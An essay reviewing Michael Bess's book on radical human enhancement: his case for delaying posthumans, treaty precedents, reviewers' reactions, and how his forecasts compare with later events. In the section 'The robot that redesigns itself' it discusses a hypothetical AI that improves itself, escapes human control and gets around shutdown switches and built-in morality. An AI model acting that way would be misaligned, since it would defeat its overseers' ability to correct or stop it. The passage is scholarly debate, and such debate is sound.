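One such danger to rights is that posthumans could cite their much greater capacities to claim a higher moral status than humans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, people commonly use the same reasoning to give humans a higher moral status than chickens.

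Bess wants to postpone creating posthumans until people know "a great deal more" about what they would be like. It is hard to see how people could learn this just by waiting, since there would be no posthumans to study. Experience with milder enhancements could supply some of the knowledge, so Bess's case depends as much on relaxing the limits in stages as on setting them.

Messerly thinks Bess's caution is a mistake. He argues that so many things could wipe out humanity that it will almost certainly die out without radical change, which justifies even a huge gamble. This would be a powerful objection to a permanent ban, but Bess mostly proposes a delay. He does write on his web page for the book that some dangers will justify banning particular categories of enhancement.

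Extinction can be almost certain in the long run without being urgent. If the risk were one in a thousand each year, humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving for 5,000 years but about a 95 percent chance of surviving for 50. Suppose, with invented numbers, that creating posthumans now has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, that 50 years of preparation would reduce this to 10 percent, and that successful posthumans would eliminate every other risk of extinction. The overall chance of survival would then be:

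| Yearly risk of extinction while waiting | Create posthumans now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 54% |

The two policies break even at a yearly risk of about 1 in 425. Messerly's conclusion therefore holds only if the near-term risk is high and preparation brings little benefit. Assuming that posthumans would eliminate the other risks also favors his argument. In the *Introduction* to his later book *Planet in Peril*, Bess (2022) notes that major asteroid impacts happen on a timescale of millions of years. The pressing dangers he describes come mostly from human inventions, and smarter beings might invent more dangerous ones.

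### Precedents for restraint

Bess knows that a moratorium would be hard to enforce. *Planet of the apps* (Thornhill, 2016) describes the two precedents that encourage Bess. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which 197 countries have ratified, governments cut the release of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in aerosols and refrigerators that were destroying the ozone layer. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, 140 scientists set ground rules for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

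The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an enhancement treaty would lack. Relatively few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. People whose refrigerators used a different coolant gave up very little, while someone who gave up an enhancement might lose a job to a rival who hadn't. Governments would have the same worry about rival countries. In the interview with Kuryla, Bess gives "the sheer awfulness of a nightmare scenario" as an example of what moved leaders in the 1980s. Kuryla remarks that other agreements, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, have followed actual catastrophes. Scientists could measure ozone loss before the worst happened, but the social effects of posthumans might become visible only once posthumans existed.

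A treaty on enhancement would also have trouble defining what it prohibited. A memory implant can be a treatment for a stroke patient and an enhancement for a healthy one, whereas a chlorofluorocarbon is the same chemical whoever uses it. Regulators would therefore have to control what happens in millions of medical consultations.

Asilomar is closer to what Bess has in mind, because scientists accepted temporary limits that authorities loosened as experience accumulated. But the scientists were restricting their own experiments, and the agencies that funded them could enforce the rules. The same approach might work for early research on radical enhancement, which would probably need rare equipment and specialist teams. It would be less effective at controlling a clinic that sells a finished product.

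### The robot that redesigns itself

Bess argues for postponement on similar grounds in an online appendix, *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. He imagines a robot with human-level intelligence and humanlike motives. Just as people exercise or go to school, the robot looks for ways to improve itself. It finds several dozen, redesigns its body and software, and becomes smarter. It then finds further improvements and makes them faster, so that the third round takes about half as long as the first. Within weeks it has become an immensely powerful being that its designers no longer recognize.

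The timing depends on the assumed speed. If the first round took a week and each later round shortened at the same steady rate, the robot could get through any number of rounds in under three and a half weeks. But improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and a robot that rebuilds its body still has to wait for parts.

Bess sees a "paradox of autonomous intelligent agency" in designing machines that could escape human control. They might cherish humans, ignore them, or mine their bodies for trace elements, and nobody could know which before building them. Bess concludes that the usual safeguards, such as shutdown switches, built-in morality and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, would fail because a machine with real autonomy would eventually find a way around them. A machine without it would be controllable but of limited use. He therefore wants to defer autonomous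 machines indefinitely, until people are "completely certain" that they would be harmless.

Bess's dilemma treats autonomy as all or nothing. Human employees make their own decisions, yet they work under laws, budgets and supervisors, and their employers can give them more freedom as they earn trust. AI agents that work for hours on their own, with limited permissions and imperfect monitoring, also fall in between. Bess could define real autonomy as the ability to escape any control, but then his dilemma would be true by definition and wouldn't help engineers judge whether a particular useful machine had become autonomous.

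He also moves too quickly from what a machine could do to what it would do. A kind person offered a drug that would make her cruel would refuse it, because she judges the offer by the values she has now. A machine with good values might likewise not want to rewrite them. The difficulty is giving it good values and checking that it has them. Bess's worry still applies here, because controls that work on a weak machine may fail on one that understands them better than its supervisors do. But complete certainty is too demanding a standard, since even parents can't be completely certain that their children will be harmless.

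In *Planet in Peril*, Bess treats AI as one of four threats to human survival, along with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. In *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents*, from the same book, he discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for "humble AI". Such an AI would try to satisfy human preferences without ever being certain what they are, so it would have a reason to let people correct it.

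## What reviewers said, and how the forecasts have fared

### The writing

Two reviewers preferred the later parts of the book to its opening survey of technologies. One, writing about the British edition, found the opening stiff and cringed on learning that the book would include short pieces of fiction, but found them a delight. The same reviewer thought the two middle parts, on justice and identity, were its main strength. Kirkus Reviews called the text after the first 70 pages "more thoughtful".

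Moody, reviewing the book for The Times of London, was more critical. He began with Ray Bradbury's remark that science fiction should prevent the future as well as predict it. He thought this was one of the better books on its subject, but doubted that any of its scenarios had the literary force or immediacy to shock the world into taking them seriously.

These opinions of the fiction are compatible, because a story about a couple exchanging memories can help a reader think about privacy without sending anyone out to protest. Moody's standard is also severe. According to Thornhill, Bess hopes that campaigners will force enhancement onto the political agenda, as environmental activists did with pollution in the 1960s. But those activists could point to dead birds and dirty rivers, while Bess can point only to invented people, and better prose would not entirely make up for that.

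Reviewers also disagreed about the book's mood. Kirkus called it "exuberant", whereas Messerly sensed fear. Ruhl found no extreme claims in it and worried only that the future could get crazier than Bess had made it. The reviewers differed partly because the cheerful predictions come early in the book and the warnings come later.

### Whether anyone will hold back

Moody expected humanity to muddle through the coming decades by improvising, and remarked that this "hasn't let us down yet". Any species that still exists has survived so far, so the record is weak evidence about a new kind of danger. Improvising has also sometimes included restraint, as when governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals.

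Thornhill reviewed the book for the Financial Times together with *Homo Deus* by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that electronic algorithms could leave humans economically and militarily useless. Thornhill thought both books were excellent, but found Bess more optimistic and his suggestions more practical. Bess could easily seem optimistic beside Harari, who compares humanity's prospects with those of the mammoth. The praise for his practicality means more, because Bess proposes treaties, self-regulation by scientists and public campaigns, all of which people have used before. Thornhill still expected populism, the Middle East and the South China Sea to occupy most politicians for the time being.

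Other readers worried about rivalry. Afflictor's *What's Happening Is Bigger Than Any One Of Us* predicted that some states and companies would push ahead to gain an advantage and others would follow, since the materials for enhancement would be less rare and less closely held than those for nuclear weapons. Ruhl asked what would stop North Korea if the United States held back on moral grounds. He still agreed with Bess that control was necessary, and added that international limits would require rigorous domestic controls on private experiments. Ruhl is Bess's colleague and friend, which is a reason to give his praise for the book somewhat less weight but doesn't affect his legal point.

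Rivalry matters more when a rival would gain more from enhancement. The evidence below suggests that a country would gain very little by giving all its students today's "smart drugs".

### Few scholarly reviews

Scholars seem to have given the book little attention. Bess's *Book Reviews* web page includes no reviews from journals of bioethics, history or science. Beacon Press lists mostly excerpts, interviews and short reviews for general readers. Messerly has a doctorate in philosophy, but he was writing for a think tank. Carl Gregg, who called the book the best recent guide he had found to coming bioethical challenges, is a Unitarian Universalist minister, not a bioethicist.

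Some scholars cite Bess, including Kornienko, who does so on inequality. *‘Beyond’ Human Enhancement* (Sachdev, 2021) cites Bess's 2007 article "Icarus 2.0" only for the point that enhancement could affect the whole world. Sachdev complains that Western writers dominate the debate and misunderstand developing countries.

Sachdev directs this complaint at Allen Buchanan, but it also exposes a gap in Bess's plan, because a moratorium in one country could harm people in another. Thailand already attracts many medical tourists, and one hospital, Bumrungrad, claimed to have treated more than 400,000 foreign patients in 2009. Private hospitals drew doctors away from public ones, which had over 6,000 new vacancies in 2005. If rich countries postponed radical enhancements, some of their citizens might buy them in Bangkok, and Thai patients with ordinary illnesses could wait longer for a doctor.

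The lack of scholarly reviews is more likely due to Bess writing for general readers and publishing with a trade press than to the book's speculative subject. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, a quantitative analysis of bioethics journals, found that none of the most prominent papers on enhancement dealt with existing technologies.

### Memory implants

Eleven years after publication, most of the dates in Bess's forecasts are still in the future, so comparing the forecasts with events mainly tests whether he got the direction and pace of change right. Some of the boldest predictions come from scientists he quotes, who were describing the prospects of their own research.

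Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, wanted to build "replacement parts for the brain". He focused on the hippocampus, which helps turn short-term experiences into long-term memories. His device records the signals entering a part of the hippocampus, calculates what that part would normally pass on, and delivers the result as electrical pulses. By 2006 his group had a microchip that could carry signals across gaps in rat hippocampal tissue, and by 2011 they could switch live rats' ability to form long-term memories on and off. Bess reports that Berger believed the first human trials "could well be taking place" around 2025.

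The first human tests came sooner. In 2018, Robert Hampson, Berger and colleagues published results from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers modeled the activity in each patient's hippocampus during correct recall, then stimulated the hippocampus in the same pattern. Short-term memory improved by 37 percent.

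Berger was therefore too cautious about the date. But these were temporary experiments in a hospital, and a useful prosthesis would have to work for years on memories more varied than a set of pictures. The experiments also did not show that healthy people would benefit enough to justify brain surgery.

Bess himself made a related forecast in a 2016 interview excerpted by Afflictor. He said that in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, people might control machines at a distance through an interface worn outside the skull. In 2012 Cathy Hutchinson, who was paralyzed after a stroke, used a brain implant to feed herself with a robotic arm. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its device into a first patient in 2024. Both devices sit inside the skull, where they can pick up signals from individual neurons or small groups of them. A wearable device has to read the same signals through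 bone, which blurs them, so success with implants is weak evidence of when Bess's version will arrive.

### Inherited and epigenetic changes

Bess cites fast-learning mice that the Princeton neuroscientist Joe Tsien engineered in 1999 by raising the activity of NR2B, a gene involved in learning and memory. Bess writes that the mice did five times better than ordinary ones on tests.

In 2001, Feng Wei, Min Zhuo and colleagues found that mice with the same change also reacted more strongly to persistent pain, which is a reason for parents to be cautious about ordering that change for a child. NR2B helps strengthen connections between neurons, and the brain uses such connections for more than memory.

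In 2016, Bess wrote that major genetic interventions were "perhaps 20 years away or more", which would be about 2036 at the earliest. He meant genetic interventions in general, but Kirkus read the book as saying that inherited changes were "several decades away". The first known attempt at inherited changes became public in 2018. He Jiankui had edited twins to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells.

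This shows that someone was willing to edit embryos much earlier than Bess's dates suggest. But disabling one gene is far easier than improving intelligence, which depends on thousands of genetic differences, each with a tiny effect. Bess's estimate for major changes could still prove right, or too early.

Bess's most distinctive prediction concerns epigenetic treatment. He told Vox that a 21-year-old might decide to use it to change how their body and mind work, including their character, in "precise, targeted ways", but he gave no firm date.

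Researchers have since made progress on precision. In 2024, Martino Cappelluti, Angelo Lombardo and colleagues gave mice a single dose of an epigenetic editor aimed at *Pcsk9*, a liver gene that affects cholesterol. Blood levels of the gene's protein fell by about half and stayed low for nearly a year. The change persisted after the researchers made the liver regrow, so new cells had inherited it from old ones. This partly answers the worry that epigenetic changes would fade after treatment.

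Human medicine is less advanced. Since 2004, American doctors have been able to prescribe azacitidine, a drug that reduces DNA methylation, for certain bone marrow disorders, but it affects many genes at once. In 2025 the company Tune Therapeutics was testing a targeted treatment in people with chronic hepatitis B, another disease of the liver. The liver is easier to target because it readily absorbs the fatty particles that carry the editor. The changes to character that Bess imagines would have to happen in the brain, which does not readily absorb them.

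### Longer health spans

Bess quotes the biologist Michael Rose of the University of California, Irvine, who thought that "in 25 years we could see" the first products to postpone human aging significantly. That would be 2040, counting from the book's publication. Bess was more careful and reported that experts disagree about whether anyone could double or triple the human health span, but his publisher advertised lives of 160 years and beyond "in full vigor and mental acuity".

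So far the trend has gone the wrong way. Armin Garmany and Andre Terzic (2024) compared life expectancy with healthy life expectancy in 183 countries. The average gap, or years lived with disease or disability, grew from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019. People were living longer but spending part of the extra time ill.

These figures describe ordinary medicine and public health, so they don't refute Rose, who was predicting a new kind of product. The timetable is a bigger problem for him. Bess's examples of longer lives come from yeast, fruit flies and mice. A mouse lives only two or three years, so researchers can see within a few years whether a drug extends its life. In people, they would need to follow thousands of volunteers for much longer, unless regulators accepted an early sign of slower aging as proof. To have a well-tested product by 2040, a company would probably need to start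 a large trial by the early 2030s.

Rose and Berger also both said "could", which makes their forecasts hard to prove wrong. If 2040 passes without an anti-aging drug, Rose can still say that one could have appeared.

### Smart drugs

Bess wrote that smart pills already "seem to work remarkably well" for many healthy people in boosting their "perceived cognitive ability", which may differ from their actual ability.

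Irena Ilieva, Joseph Boland and Martha Farah (2013) gave 46 healthy young adults the stimulant Adderall on one occasion and a placebo on another. The drug made little difference to their scores on tests of memory, creativity and other abilities, but people thought they had done better when they took it. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled many experiments and found small average benefits from methylphenidate (Ritalin), at about 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, at about 0.12. Effects of that size on an IQ test would be about three points for methylphenidate and two for modafinil. Beacon Press's page for the book mentions future enhancements roughly equivalent to doubling or tripling IQ.

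A drug can also change how people work without improving the result. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) asked 40 healthy people to solve puzzles by packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. People tried harder on methylphenidate, modafinil or dextroamphetamine, but the quality of their effort fell. Someone who spends longer on a problem and feels more motivated could easily mistake this for being smarter.

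Modafinil may still be useful to tired people. *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* (Evans, Gross and Shandler, 2025) mentions its use by pilots as an example of enhancement, but in a sleepy pilot it mostly restores the alertness that a good night's sleep would provide. The evidence does not support the idea that current pills could produce anyone like Gillian, who runs seven experiments at once.

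### The Enhanced Games

In Bess's view, enhancement drugs had already destabilized sport. In 2016 he described an arms race "with no end in sight" between regulators and the makers of illicit drugs. The book considers whether sport might split into enhanced and unenhanced versions.

A similar split appeared in May 2026 at the first Enhanced Games, in Las Vegas. The event encouraged athletes to use performance-enhancing drugs, but *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids* (Murphy, 2026) reports that only one world record was beaten. That would have disappointed anyone expecting superhuman performances, but it doesn't show that the drugs have little effect. World records are set by the best athletes on their best days, and some record holders may have doped without getting caught. Comparing each athlete's results before and after taking the drugs would be a fairer test.

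Money may have attracted athletes as much as the drugs did. Folsom (2026) reported before the event, in *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format*, that every competitor was due to earn something. The swimmer Hunter Armstrong, who took part without using drugs, told Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, that eight national-team swimmers had since asked how to enter the next Games, including world champions and Olympic gold medalists. Bess was right that sport might divide, but athletes can evidently compete on the enhanced side for money without enhancing themselves.

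The organizers have also offered $10 million to anyone who breaks Usain Bolt's 100-meter record in 2027. Bolt set the record, 9.58 seconds, in 2009. Lewis (2026), in *Why the Enhanced Games offer of $US10 million*, thinks the offer is unlikely to succeed.

### The wild card came first

Bess treated artificial intelligence as one of four wild cards, separate from his main forecasts about drugs, devices and genes. He also warned against the "Terminator fallacy", which Gregg explains as imagining machines as enemies when they will increasingly become part of us. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Machines have overtaken people at some kinds of intellectual work before anyone has produced a strongly enhanced person, so Harari's emphasis on algorithms fits the past decade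 better than Bess's emphasis on bodies. AI might still bring Bess's biological forecasts forward by speeding up research, although researchers testing a drug against aging would have to wait for the volunteers to age.
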